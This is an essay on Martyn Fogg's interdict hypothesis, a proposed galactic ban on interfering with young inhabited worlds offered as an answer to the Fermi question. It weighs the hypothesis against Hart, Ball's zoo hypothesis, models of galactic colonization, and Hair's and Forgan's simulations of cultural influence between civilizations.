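# Fogg's Interdict Hypothesis: A Galactic Quarantine as an Answer to the Fermi Question

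## The Fermi question and the zoo hypothesis

The Fermi question is why we see no sign of other civilizations if the Galaxy is old enough for them to have reached us. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. Two possible answers are that no other civilizations exist and that they exist but deliberately avoid us. The interdict hypothesis, which Martyn Fogg published in the journal *Icarus* in 1987, is a version of the second answer, in which the first civilizations to spread through the Galaxy agreed to a ban (the interdict) on interfering with younger inhabited worlds. It most closely resembles the zoo hypothesis, which the radio astronomer John Ball published in the same journal in 1973.

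An argument about time turned Fermi's question into a problem. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, credits David Viewing with first making that argument explicit, in 1975. Planets are common, physics and chemistry work the same way everywhere, and life appeared early in Earth's history, so one would expect life to be common too. Technology took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth. But the Galaxy's rocky planets are about 7 billion years old on average, so if evolution elsewhere keeps roughly Earth's pace, the typical technological species should be some 2.5 billion years ahead of us. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption about pace, which we know from only one planet.

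### Hart's argument

Most later writers argue with Michael Hart's version of the Fermi question. *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975) starts from "Fact A", the observation that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. Visitors may have come in the past, but none stayed to settle. Hart's own explanation was that there is nobody to come. He sorted the rival explanations into four groups (space travel is infeasible, extraterrestrials choose not to come, they have not had time to come, or they came but are not here now) and tried to refute each.

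Hart assessed the feasibility of interstellar travel for ships flying at a tenth of the speed of light. Such a ship would take 88 years to reach Sirius, one of the nearest stars. Hart thought this tolerable for a crew that sleeps through the trip, lives for millennia or raises children on board. The fuel requirement is modest if the ship runs on nuclear fusion. A ship of mass M at that speed has a kinetic energy of about 0.005 Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen releases about 0.007 Fc², and Hart assumed that a third of this energy goes into moving the ship, which gives F = 2.14 M. Ship and fuel together then have a mass of 3.14 M. Because the ship must also carry the fuel for slowing down, the factor of 3.14 applies twice, and the ship sets out with about nine times its own mass in fuel.

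Hart estimated the crossing time by supposing that a civilization sends expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and that each colony later does the same. With no pause between trips, the frontier moves outward at a tenth of the speed of light and crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If the colonists wait about as long between voyages as a voyage lasts, the time roughly doubles. Hart rounded this up to 2 million years. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, some 5,000 times as long. If extraterrestrials have not had time to reach us, the first star-travelling species must have taken nearly all of those 10 billion years to appear, and we must have followed less than 2 million years later. Hart called that a remarkable coincidence.

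Later estimates of the time needed to settle the Galaxy are longer, but the argument still holds. Brin (1983), in *The Great Silence*, also found that if settlement is possible at speeds well below light speed, space-faring species or their machines should be present throughout the Galaxy. An unsigned lecture summary of Brin's paper, *The 'Great Silence'*, gives about 60 million years for ships that fly at less than a tenth of light speed and travel no more than 5 parsecs (16 light-years) at a time. The summary also mentions other authors' estimate of 2 billion years, which drops to 500 million once the Galaxy's rotation helps to spread the colonists. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, puts the usual range at 1 million to 100 million years. Even the upper figure is less than a fortieth of the Earth's age of about 4.5 billion years.

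That leaves the possibility that they stay away by choice. Hart called such explanations "sociological", and his reply to them is the part of the paper that matters most for the interdict. If the inhabitants of a planet of Vega cared only for spiritual contemplation in 600,000 BC, their descendants one or two thousand years later may have had other interests. Even if the Vegans never changed, we could not infer from their habits how the inhabitants of Procyon, Sirius or Altair behave. A sociological explanation works only if it holds for every species in the Galaxy, at every time after that species learns to travel between the stars. A motive that restrained 90 percent of them would not be enough. Hart named Ball's zoo among the explanations that fail in this way, and concluded that we are probably the first civilization in the Galaxy.

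Hart's expectation of expansion also rests on a single case, ours, but it assumes less than the zoo hypothesis does. Settlers could fill the Galaxy if just one species expanded, whereas Earth remains free of them only if every species that could come stays away.

### Ball's zoo

The idea of a deliberate quarantine is older than Hart's argument. In the 1930s the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky suggested that more advanced beings leave humanity alone so that its culture can develop independently. He attributed the puzzle to other people without naming them, according to *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025).

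Ball's three-page paper, *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), takes the opposite starting point to Hart's. Ball suggests that intelligent life may be "almost ubiquitous", and that its failure to interact with us makes sense if "they have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo". Many people interested in the subject pictured aliens who were trying to talk to us. Ball thought this unlikely and called the zoo hypothesis "the antithesis of this idea", in a passage reproduced in IFLScience's *The Zoo Hypothesis*. He also predicted that we shall never find them, because they do not want us to and have the technology to make sure of it, a passage quoted in Nielsen's *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (2015). A detection could refute that prediction, but continued silence cannot confirm it, because we would also hear nothing if the Galaxy were empty.

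Ball set out more of the reasoning in a conference paper twelve years later. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Ball (1985) accepted that crossing times are short, and wrote that humanity could take over the Galaxy with unmanned probes in a few hundred thousand years, unless somebody else already has. Ball expected astronomers to find many planets around other stars, and life to arise wherever and whenever it can. Civilizations much older than ours would then exist. They would know about us, because the Sun, the Earth and humanity are all conspicuous and any advanced civilization would catalogue the Galaxy's living worlds as soon as it could. Ball inferred that these civilizations have chosen not to announce themselves, because we would have noticed if they had.

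Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, summarizes the motives Ball's 1973 proposal gives extraterrestrials for avoiding contact. They may consider us too primitive, think it dangerous to interfere with a civilization at our stage, or want to keep us as a specimen for their anthropologists and historians. In 1985 Ball added an argument from Kuiper and Morris (1977) that complete contact with a superior civilization would stop our further development. Because they would already know almost everything, we would have nothing left to discover and would become permanent pupils. Ball gave less weight to the fear that contact would destroy our culture. He reasoned that cultures destroy each other when they are close enough in development to compete, and that there may be no civilization in the Galaxy that close to us.

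These reasons seem to explain less than they need to. Contact can spoil a species' research only if the species does research, and humans have existed for a tiny fraction of the Earth's history. Crawford points out that nobody has ever taken over the Earth for their own purposes, because otherwise we would not be here with our evolutionary history intact. So the keepers of the zoo must have protected the planet through the billions of years when it held little besides microbes. Concern for human culture could not explain that, though a taste for wilderness could.

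In a 2004 revision of the 1985 piece, Ball noted a different difficulty, that if aliens are hiding from us, they must care about us, "else why bother to hide?" He favoured an intermediate position, in which a few alien scientists find the Earth worth studying and everyone else has never heard of it, much as an entomologist knows a species of army ant that means nothing to most people. This is rather believable, but it is hard to see who would keep the uninterested majority from wandering into the Solar System by accident, or from broadcasting in our direction for reasons of their own.

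The same problem appears in Ball's list of possible answers to the question. The list has ten categories, from "no other civilizations" to a supernatural god, and two of them are versions of the zoo: discreet study by a few scientists, and detailed but inconspicuous study. In both versions of the piece, Ball thought a combination was most likely, with one civilization watching us closely, another too primitive to know that we exist, and so on. Civilizations with separate origins would be expected to vary in this way, but that variety makes a zoo hard to maintain because a single dissenting civilization could ruin it.

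Forgan argues that a policy of leaving us alone can hold only if a single civilization is within contact range of us, or if a universal law or treaty forbids interference. The first condition fits badly with Ball's premise that intelligent life is nearly everywhere. A crowded Galaxy therefore needs the law or treaty, along with what Forgan calls uniformity of motive, meaning that every civilization able to reach or signal us must choose not to. This might be brought about by what the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell called the "Galactic Club", a community of civilizations that are in contact with one another and share rules. According to Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, the members of such a club would need to be within reach of each other's signals, agree on norms of conduct, and have some way of dealing with violations.

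Humanity, the only civilization we know, gives little reason to think that the necessary norm against intervention comes naturally. Frank Drake, a founder of the radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence, considered an ethic against intervening in other civilizations as a possible answer to the Fermi question. He found no support for it in human history and no evidence that we would embrace it if we were the colonizers.

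### Hard and soft solutions

Hart's complaint about sociological explanations has since become a general standard for judging answers to the Fermi question. Brin's *The 'Great Silence'* assumes "non-exclusiveness", meaning that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. Ćirković turns this into a rule of parsimony that favors explanations with few independent causes. A "hard" solution meets this rule, but a "soft" one does not, because it needs many separate actors to behave alike with nothing to make them do so.

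Ćirković's example of a hard solution is a gamma-ray burst, an extremely energetic explosion that could cause mass extinctions over a large part of the Galaxy and so halt the evolution of technological species on many planets at once. The example of a soft solution is nuclear self-destruction. A war that destroys one old civilization explains the silence of that civilization and no other, so the answer has to assume that all of them destroy themselves soon after inventing nuclear weapons. (Hard solutions can have other faults. Forgan notes that gamma-ray bursts sterilize planets out to a few kiloparsecs at most, roughly 10,000 light-years, and that even this is in dispute.)

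An explanation that allows even rare exceptions becomes less likely to hold as the number of civilizations grows. Suppose that 10,000 civilizations could have reached us, and that each independently has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving us alone for good. The chance that all of them do so is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. These inputs are invented, but the real number of civilizations could be far larger. Crawford calculates that if every factor in the Drake equation (the standard formula for estimating how many civilizations exist) takes its most optimistic value, about 10 billion technological species should have arisen over the history of the Galaxy.

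Ćirković classes both the zoo and the interdict hypotheses as soft because they presume cultural uniformity on a very large scale. Crawford also doubts this uniformity. If technological species have been common, Crawford regards deliberate concealment as the most plausible explanation of the silence, but sees no reason why many of them would keep the same rules, and so reluctantly leans toward the view that such species have been very rare. Softness is a reason to rank an answer low, but a soft answer could still be true, and Ćirković concedes that nobody has found a clearly hard solution that satisfies every other methodological demand.

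The multiplication above also assumes that the civilizations' choices are independent. If the restraint of all 10,000 has a common origin, the relevant number is the probability that this origin occurred and its influence lasted, which might be low or high but does not automatically shrink with each new arrival. Brin's assumption already leaves room for this, since it allows for a mechanism that enforces conformity. In a passage quoted by Science Frontiers, Brin suggested that a long-lived elder culture might have "instilled a tradition of respect for the hidden potential of life" in the space-faring species that came after it. This explanation needs an account of how some culture came early enough to set the terms for the rest, why it would have chosen restraint, and how its rule reached civilizations that did not yet exist. Fogg set out to provide one in his 1987 paper.

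## An early-settled Galaxy and the origin of the ban

Martyn Fogg trained as a dentist and became known for writing about terraforming, the engineering of other planets to make them habitable. His 1987 paper is titled *Temporal Aspects of the Interaction among the First Galactic Civilizations*, with "interdict hypothesis" only in the subtitle. It describes a history that begins before the Earth existed and ends with the ban. Fogg (1988), *Extraterrestrial Intelligence and The Interdict Hypothesis*, presented the idea to general readers of the science fiction magazine *Analog* and was nominated for the magazine's best fact article award. Stephen Webb summarizes the 1987 model in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens … Where Is Everybody?* (second edition, 2015), a survey of 75 answers to the Fermi question in which the interdict is number 8.

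### From empires to a ban

By Webb's account, Fogg built a simple model of how the early civilizations arise, expand and interact. Each spreads from its home and acquires what Webb calls an "empire". With plausible-looking parameter values, the Galaxy fills quickly. Some values produce a few species with large empires and others produce many with small ones, but whatever the values, colonists fill the Galaxy before the Solar System forms. Webb does not give the values, so it is hard to judge how wide a range Fogg tried.

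Fogg then argues that once nearly every star supports intelligent life, the Galaxy enters a "steady state". The urge to expand fades, and civilizations solve the problems of aggression, territoriality and population growth. Intelligent species become more evenly mixed, and an age of communication begins. They reach what Fogg calls "an enhanced level of understanding [and] mutual agreement", and a Galactic Club forms. We would now be billions of years into this era.

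A model of expansion can explain only how the Galaxy filled up. The rest of the hypothesis is an argument about behaviour, and it depends heavily on civilisations losing the urge to expand. A shortage of free stars would stop expansion even if none of them lost that urge, but any civilisation that still wanted to expand would be looking for an unoccupied system like ours.

Fogg therefore needs a reason for settlers to value a living world more when it is left alone. His reason, as Webb explains it, is that knowledge is the most valuable resource in the steady state, and a planet with life is a non-renewable source of it. Settlers who took over the planet would destroy what made it worth studying. They would also give up little by leaving it alone, since Fogg estimated that only 0.6 percent of stars have a life-bearing planet, a figure Webb calls debatable. Civilizations that live in space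 arks, a possibility Webb takes from Isaac Asimov, would not need those systems anyway, because they could use any star.

This motive fits the Earth's long microbial past better than most of Ball's do. Even a planet with only microbes is an evolutionary experiment that nobody can rerun, which is a reason to protect it long before anything on it can think. In Fogg's version, a civilization visited the Earth billions of years ago, found primitive organisms and placed the Solar System under the ban, so humans evolved inside an existing reserve.

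In a Galaxy of 250 billion stars, the 0.6 percent comes to 1.5 billion protected systems. At the density of stars near the Sun, there would be one roughly every 40 light-years, so every settled region would contain many of them. Distance could not protect them, so the ban would depend on their neighbours obeying it.

Wanting knowledge does not guarantee good behaviour either. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, also expects advanced civilizations to gather information secretly from inhabited planets, but expects them to destroy potential rivals before they become dangerous. A civilization could follow that policy and still leave microbes alone for billions of years. Fogg's milder outcome requires the steady state to have eliminated aggression first.

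What Fogg adds to Ball's zoo is mainly a common cause for the uniform restraint that both hypotheses need. The oldest civilizations agreed on the rule after they had filled the Galaxy, and every later species evolved in territory where the rule was already in force. (Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, later approached the influence of a first civilization on its successors through inter-arrival times, the intervals between one civilization's appearance and the next.)

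### Did the Galaxy fill before the Earth formed?

Whether the Galaxy could have been settled before the Earth formed depends heavily on the age of the first Earth-like planets. As a rough illustration, which is not Fogg's own calculation, suppose that these planets formed 9.3 billion years ago and that technology takes 4.5 billion years to appear, as it did here. The first technological civilization then appears 4.8 billion years ago. If settlers need 100 million years to cross the Galaxy, they finish 4.7 billion years ago, about 200 million years before the Earth formed.

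The margin is thin, because if technology took 5 billion years to appear, the filling would end 4.2 billion years ago, when the Earth already existed. But the first civilization would come from wherever evolution ran fastest, and there is no reason to think that was on Earth. A single planet that needed only 4 billion years would move the end of the filling back to 5.2 billion years ago. This calculation cannot support Fogg's stronger finding that the order of events holds for every choice of parameters.

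A planet of median age gives a very different date. If that age is 6.4 billion years, technology appears 1.9 billion years ago and the filling of the Galaxy ends about 1.8 billion years ago. Recent figures for planet ages give similar dates. Lane cites a 2017 estimate by Ćirković that the median potentially habitable planet is about 2 billion years older than the Earth, or roughly 6.5 billion years old. Crawford uses an average of about 7 billion years, which would put the end of the filling 2.4 billion years ago. The oldest suitable planets matter more here, since half of all such planets are older than the median, but none of these figures gives their age. The figures are relevant if the early planets were for some reason bad places for life and the first civilizations came from typical ones.

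In that case Fogg's sequence has a problem, because the agreement comes after the Galaxy is filled. An Earth that formed after that would never have been in the path of an expanding civilization. But if the filling ended 1.8 billion years ago, settlers reached the Solar System while still expanding, before a Galactic Club existed to stop them. They would have left the Earth alone only if the first arrivals had already chosen restraint. That is possible, but it brings back the soft assumption that Fogg's history was supposed to replace.

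The early date raises a smaller difficulty, because a newly formed Earth had no life for the ban to protect. Civilizations that already occupied nearly every other star would have had to leave this one empty until life appeared. Perhaps planets no longer interested them, as the idea of space arks suggests, or perhaps they protected young planets in the hope that life would appear. Life appeared early in the Earth's history, so the lifeless period was short by galactic standards, but it was long compared with the time settlers would have needed to move in.

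### Slow expansion and empty borders

All of this assumes that the Galaxy did fill. Newman and Sagan's *Galactic Civilizations* (1978), a report that led to a paper in *Icarus* three years later, argued that it probably did not. They thought Hart had confused the speed of a ship with the speed at which settlement spreads. A new colony needs time to grow before it can send out colonists, and a civilization that lasts must keep its population growth low. If a population grew by 2 percent a year, the rate they gave for humanity, even settlers moving at the speed of light could not keep up with that growth for more than about 500 years.

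Newman and Sagan borrowed their mathematics from population biology. In their main model, each region's population grows to the limit its environment can support, and emigrants move from crowded regions to emptier ones. Worlds deep inside the settled region have only full neighbours, so colonists set out only from the frontier. The frontier then advances at a steady speed of roughly √(Dγ), where γ is the yearly rate of population growth and D is a diffusion coefficient that depends on how many people emigrate and how far they go. Because of the square root, a hundredfold increase in the growth rate makes the frontier only ten times faster.

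Newman and Sagan assumed that the population grows by 0.01 percent a year and that one hundred-millionth of it emigrates each year. For the Earth, that would mean launching a space city of about 10,000 people once a century. With habitable systems about 10 light-years apart, the frontier would advance by roughly one parsec (3.26 light-years) every million years. At that speed it would take about 30 billion years to cross the Galaxy, more than twice the age of the universe. They calculated that the nearest civilization would have to last 33 million years for its frontier to reach us, or 13 billion years with zero population growth. They concluded that nobody has colonized the Earth because there are too many worlds to settle in the time a civilization is likely to spend on colonization.

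If this is right, the interdict is unnecessary and also has no basis, because nobody ever controlled enough of the Galaxy to set rules for everyone else. Yet the same report contains an early version of Fogg's rule. Newman and Sagan did not rule out an unbreakable "Codex Galactica", a law against colonizing or contacting planets that already have inhabitants, and Webb uses their phrase for the agreement in Fogg's scenario. But Newman and Sagan also thought a galactic empire implausible, so it is unclear who would enforce such a law.

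Their case for slow expansion also has a weakness, since it requires every long-lived civilization to keep emigration low throughout its history. The astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues later called this kind of assumption the "monocultural fallacy". We can reasonably expect such civilizations to limit their populations, because unlimited growth fails everywhere, but people may migrate for reasons other than crowding, and even slow-growing civilizations can send out ships.

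Bainbridge (1984), in *Computer simulation of cultural drift*, simulated colonization by societies whose cultures change at random in matters of little practical importance to their members. Expansion was slower than in earlier models and produced civilizations with highly irregular shapes. Habitable worlds remained uncolonized even close to the home worlds of large civilizations. On this model, Earth could have been left empty in the middle of settled space without a ban. Drift would also threaten a ban that did exist, since a rule against disturbing microbes on another planet seems like a custom that a society could lose without noticing.

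A year later, Edwin Turner used equations from theoretical ecology to argue that competition between colonizing civilizations could keep the Galaxy from filling. The Earth might then lie in an empty border zone between two of them. In Fogg's hypothesis, by contrast, civilizations stop competing once they have filled the Galaxy. Turner also cited then-new evidence that the Galaxy's disk was substantially younger than astronomers had thought, which would leave colonists less time to fill it. This would also make Fogg's timeline less plausible, though average planet ages of 6 or 7 billion years limit how young the disk can be. A border zone could easily explain why nobody has come in the past million years, but one that stayed empty for billions of years while the stars around it moved would be almost as remarkable as a lasting ban.

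### Settlement among moving stars

Most older models treat the stars as fixed, but *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) lets them move. In its model, probes have limited speed and range, settlers need time between launches, and only a fraction of star systems are usable. The stars drift relative to one another at about 30 kilometres per second, as they do near the Sun. The researchers derived a formula for how fast the frontier of settlement advances and checked it against simulations of 10,000 usable systems, in which each settled system sends its next probe to the unsettled one it can reach soonest.

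When usable systems are plentiful and the probes are fast, the frontier moves at nearly the speed of the probes. When such systems are rare, settlers have to wait for one to drift within range, and the fastest stars carry the frontier forward at about 100 kilometres per second. Even then, it crosses the Galaxy within 300 million years. One settled system becomes 100 billion after about 36 doublings, so there is also enough time to fill in the space behind the frontier unless a typical system waits more than 270 million years between launches.

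These results support Fogg's first premise and are hard to reconcile with Newman and Sagan. Their frontier advances at one parsec per million years, or about 1 kilometre per second. The stars themselves move much faster, so settled stars would carry their inhabitants well ahead of it. Newman and Sagan could still be right that civilizations stop colonizing too soon, but the motion of the stars rules out such a slow frontier. At the upper limit of 300 million years, however, Fogg's earlier illustration would have no margin left, because the Galaxy would not be filled until 4.5 billion years ago, about when the Earth formed.

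The second half of the study is less helpful to the interdict hypothesis. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues asked what happens after the frontier has passed, if settlements die out and others replace them. The share of usable systems that are occupied settles at 1 − T<sub>l</sub>/T<sub>s</sub>, where T<sub>l</sub> is the typical time between launches and T<sub>s</sub> is the lifetime of a settlement. If settlements last a million years and launch a successful probe every 500,000 years, half of the usable systems are occupied. If they die before they can launch, the formula gives an empty Galaxy.

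To test this, the researchers ran 117 simulations, and some contained settlements where the formula predicted none. By chance, usable systems lie closer together in some places than in others. Neighbours in these clusters kept resettling one another after each collapse, while large regions around them stayed empty. In one run, where a few clusters of some tens of systems persisted, a system had an 89 percent chance of going at least a million years without settlers. In another example, with 3 percent of systems usable and settlements that last a million years, the chance was about 10 percent. So the Earth could be empty today in an inhabited Galaxy without a ban or any shared motive. This explanation would be a hard solution in Ćirković's sense.

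A million years, however, is a tiny part of the Earth's history. If the 89 percent chance applied independently to each successive million years, the Earth's chance of going 100 million years without settlers would be about 1 in 115,000. The true chance could be higher because empty regions may last, but the Sun and its neighbours drift about 100 light-years relative to one another every million years, which makes it hard for the Sun to stay in the same empty region for long.

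Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues answer that settlers may have come and gone. A settlement that lasted 10,000 years, 4 billion years ago, would almost certainly have left no trace in today's geological record. This weakens Hart's inference from an empty Earth to an empty Galaxy. But the answer is less convincing for the whole of Earth's past, in which Crawford finds no obvious interference with evolution. A frequently settled Galaxy would have sent many visitors over billions of years, and each would have had to leave without changing the course of life here in any way we can recognize. Settlers who brought microbes would have had to remove those too. The interdict explains this long record more directly, but it requires assuming a rule that lasted as long.

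Inhabited planets may also be unsuitable for settlement. The "Aurora effect" in the study's title comes from Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which a planet that looks habitable turns out to be impossible to settle. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that the Earth's biology might be incompatible with that of settlers, and add that long-lived civilizations might leave native life alone because they have learned to value it. The biological explanation is attractive because each civilization might learn separately that living planets are dangerous, without any agreement between them. But it would protect only the Earth's surface. Settlers would still have no reason to avoid the asteroids or the outer planets, which may be more useful to a civilization that lives in space arks.

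## Whether one rule could bind the whole Galaxy

A ban that has kept settlers out of the Solar System for billions of years must have bound everyone who could have come here. As Forgan notes, a single message or spacecraft would break it completely. Even one faction within a civilization could do so with a powerful transmitter.

### Independent choices and a shared rule

Suppose that 300 civilizations could reach or signal us, and that each has a 1 percent chance of ever breaking the ban. If they choose independently, the chance that none of them breaks it is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. If they all inherit one rule and either all keep it or all break it, the chance is 99 percent. The interdict hypothesis relies on a common origin for the civilizations' restraint to raise the chance from the first figure to the second.

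Even a small chance that civilizations stray independently can make unbroken silence much less likely. Suppose the shared rule still has a 99 percent chance of surviving, but each civilization also has a 0.1 percent chance of straying on its own. The chance of unbroken silence then drops to 73 percent. If the chance of straying alone is 1 percent, the chance of silence falls back to about 5 percent, and the common origin makes almost no difference.

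Even if every civilization shared the rule, it might not last. The Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago. For the rule to have at least even odds of surviving that long, its chance of collapsing in any given million years must be no more than about 1 in 6,500. No human institution has lasted even 10,000 years. The risk might fall with time, since strong habits or machinery may sustain a rule that has already held for 100 million years, but that is a further assumption.

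Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024), raise the same difficulty. The rules may have had to hold ever since the first colonizing civilization appeared. The article credits the physicist Amri Wandel with a way to shorten that period. If extraterrestrials care only about technological societies, they would have had to hide from us for only a few thousand years, or perhaps a few hundred. But then something else has to explain why nobody settled here during the billions of years before that.

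The quarantine agreement must cover nearly the whole Galaxy, as Centauri Dreams points out, following Brin. Stars at different distances from the galactic centre orbit at different rates, so the civilizations closest to us change over time.

### The monocultural fallacy

Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, called the mistake Hart had found in sociological explanations the "monocultural fallacy". Their examples include a refusal to let immature species join an interstellar club. Such a motive would have to cover only a few cases if only a few spacefaring species had ever arisen, but Wright and colleagues argue that this amounts to saying that intelligent life is rare, which was Hart's conclusion.

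Fogg's hypothesis partly answers the objection that different species would act differently, since it explains why they would share a motive. But Wright and colleagues extend the objection to single species. Europeans before the 15th century had little interest in crossing the Atlantic, but a subculture among them crossed it anyway. A culture holds together through communication and collective action, and both become very slow between stars. They write that an interstellar Napoleon could not control colonies farther away than light travels in a lifetime. A species that settles many stars therefore becomes what they call a "supercivilization", a large set of separate cultures that share an origin but cannot coordinate. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) likewise treats the speed of light as an obstacle to coordinated avoidance of contact.

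A ruler who lives 100 years could oversee only systems within 100 light-years. If protected systems lie about 40 light-years apart, as Fogg's figures imply, that is roughly 65 of the 1.5 billion. A being that lived for a million years could exchange several messages with the far side of the Galaxy, so the argument is weaker against very long-lived beings whose cultures change slowly. We have no idea whether such beings exist.

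Time dilation offers another way around the limit. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* describes a civilization that lives on ships moving so close to the speed of light that their clocks run up to 10,000 times slower than ours. Its members could cross the Galaxy in about a century of their own time, so they might keep a single culture. But they would be bad at enforcing a quarantine, because the crew of a ship heading towards us at that speed would see all of human civilization go by in less than a year and have little time to notice a newcomer and respond.

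The cultures of a supercivilization could still inherit a common rule. Wright and colleagues allow that such cultures share features because of their common origin, and a ban on disturbing living planets could be one of them. But the cultures have no way to correct one another when the ban begins to fade. To survive the kind of cultural drift that Bainbridge simulated, the ban would have to matter to the people who keep it, or somebody would have to enforce it.

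### A single founder

Hair suggested that a common rule could have originated with the first civilization. The fullest open account of this work is Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012). Hair started from the astronomer Charles Lineweaver's estimate that planets began forming about 9.3 billion years ago. Allowing 600 million years for life to appear and another 3.7 billion for complex land animals, Hair estimated that conditions could have supported intelligence for the past 5 billion years. Hair then simulated civilizations arising at random times and measured the gaps between them.

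According to Forgan, who later reran the model, Hair drew the arrival times from a bell curve centred on 13 billion years. The runs contained 100, 1,000 or 10,000 civilizations, with standard deviations from 650 million to 1.5 billion years. Most arrivals in a bell curve fall near the middle and the earliest are far apart, so the first civilization can be alone for a long time even in a Galaxy that later becomes crowded.

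Forgan reports that in Hair's simulations this period lasted up to about 300 million years. Hair, as quoted by Centauri Dreams, considers head starts of 10 million, 100 million and 500 million years. Forgan's rerun, with 10,000 repetitions instead of 100, produced a maximum of about 2 billion years. The figures are extremes from a random process, and more repetitions turn up rarer cases, so none of them should be read as typical.

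Even 100 million years would be enough to take over the Galaxy. In a later model by Hair and Andrew Hedman, which Centauri Dreams also describes, settlers spread through the Galaxy in less than 50 million years with ships that travel at no more than 1 percent of the speed of light. Hair suggested that the first civilization to gain such control could start an "unbroken chain of taboo" against aggressive colonization, and that the tradition might outlast its founder.

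Fogg's hypothesis needs a pact among several civilizations, while Hair's needs only one founder, whose rule later civilizations adopt because it is already there when they arrive. Hair's version assumes less at the start, because nobody has to negotiate. But it makes everything depend on the founder's preference, and a founder with different tastes could just as easily have started a tradition of settling every planet. In Fogg's version, the civilizations' shared situation (a full Galaxy in which knowledge is scarce) is supposed to push them towards restraint whatever they were like before.

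Hair's founding civilization may also have appeared after the Earth formed. If the arrival times are counted from the Big Bang, 13.7 billion years ago, the first of 10,000 civilizations would typically appear about 6.5 billion years ago with the widest bell curve, 4.5 billion years ago with a standard deviation of 1 billion years, and 3.2 billion years ago with the narrowest. Only the widest curve clearly places the founder before the Earth.

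### Broken chains and separate cliques

Forgan objected in 2011 that a head start in time is not enough, because influence also has to cross space. Suppose that one civilization appears a time T after the previous one and a distance d away from it. Forgan's test of hegemony is the quantity

H = c²T² − d²,

where c is the speed of light. If H is positive, a signal from the older civilization can arrive before the younger one is able to receive it, so the younger one grows up under the older one's influence. If H is negative, the younger civilization develops its own customs first, and the "chain of culture" breaks.

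Forgan applied the test to Hair's arrival times and placed the civilizations at random in a ring between 7,000 and 9,000 parsecs from the galactic centre. H swung between positive and negative values for all five sets of parameters, so Forgan concluded that no single culture could establish total hegemony.

This result looks wrong for galaxies with fewer civilizations. Light crosses the ring in about 59,000 years, while 100 civilizations spread over billions of years usually appear tens of millions of years apart, so nearly every signal should arrive in time. The cause may be an error in units, because the paper converts an H of 2,000 (in square kiloparsecs) into a lead of about 50 million years, but its own formula gives about 146,000 years. With the correct speed of light and the widest bell curve, a rough calculation gives a broken link in about one in 16 galaxies with 100 civilizations.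 A galaxy with 1,000 civilizations would have about six broken links, and one with 10,000 would have about 600.

So Forgan's conclusion seems right for a crowded Galaxy but doubtful for a sparse one. Forgan also found breaks in more realistic simulations, which generate stars and planets from the Galaxy's known history. The doubt about units applies at least to the version with strict conditions for complex life, in which the gaps between civilizations reach about 300 million years.

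The chain may also survive a broken link. The test compares each civilization only with the one just before it, and a newcomer that has not heard from that predecessor may have heard from a much older one. Forgan accepts that a very long-lived early civilization could repair the chain, but considers this an improbable extra requirement.

In a 2016 study, Forgan examined how many separate groups civilizations would form. He placed them in a wider ring, from 6,000 to 10,000 parsecs, and gave each an arrival time and a lifetime. The earliest civilization leads the first group, which includes every civilization its signals can reach in time. The earliest one left out leads a second group, and so on until every civilization belongs to a group. Forgan ran the simulation 30 times for each choice of parameters.

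When civilizations lasted about 100,000 years and their arrival times had a standard deviation of 1 million years, the number of groups fell to about three once there were more than 1,000 civilizations. When the standard deviation was 100 million years, each civilization formed its own group until there were more than 300. According to the paper's abstract, a single Galactic Club requires a relatively large number of civilizations, average lifetimes of several million years, and arrivals no more than a few million years apart. Otherwise the Galaxy contains what Forgan calls "Galactic Cliques".

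The body of the paper gives a much lower threshold for lifetimes, about 250,000 years in a population of 500 civilizations. The abstract's figure is easier to believe because, even with the smallest standard deviation, the civilizations' arrivals span about 6 million years, and a leader that has to be in contact with all of them must live about that long.

Hair and Forgan reach opposite conclusions about what timing favors a single galactic rule. Hair favors a long gap after the first civilization arises, so that it has time to establish itself, while Forgan favors civilizations arising close together. They disagree largely because of how they treat lifetimes. A civilization that dies after 100,000 years cannot meet one that appears 100 million years later, but Hair assumes that the first civilization's tradition, or its control of territory, can outlive it.

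### Newcomers in a settled Galaxy

Forgan's civilizations do not settle the Galaxy. In the 2011 simulations they colonize at most the other planets of their own star, and in the 2016 model they stay where they arose and influence one another only by signals. In Fogg's hypothesis, by contrast, newcomers evolve inside territory that others have held for billions of years. The nearest civilization that keeps the rule may be only a few light-years from a new one, and has had plenty of time to reach it. Forgan's results therefore count against a rule that spreads by radio from scattered home worlds, but do not show that a settled Galaxy could not keep one.

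Forgan's cliques are more relevant to the period before the agreement, because Fogg's first civilizations also arise far apart and develop their own customs before they meet. Forgan expects cliques that come into contact to hold very different views about the rights and responsibilities of intelligent beings. They may agree, or they may decide to tolerate their differences, and a clique that keeps its treaties can abandon them later as its membership changes. Fogg's steady state requires all these negotiations to reach one particular outcome.

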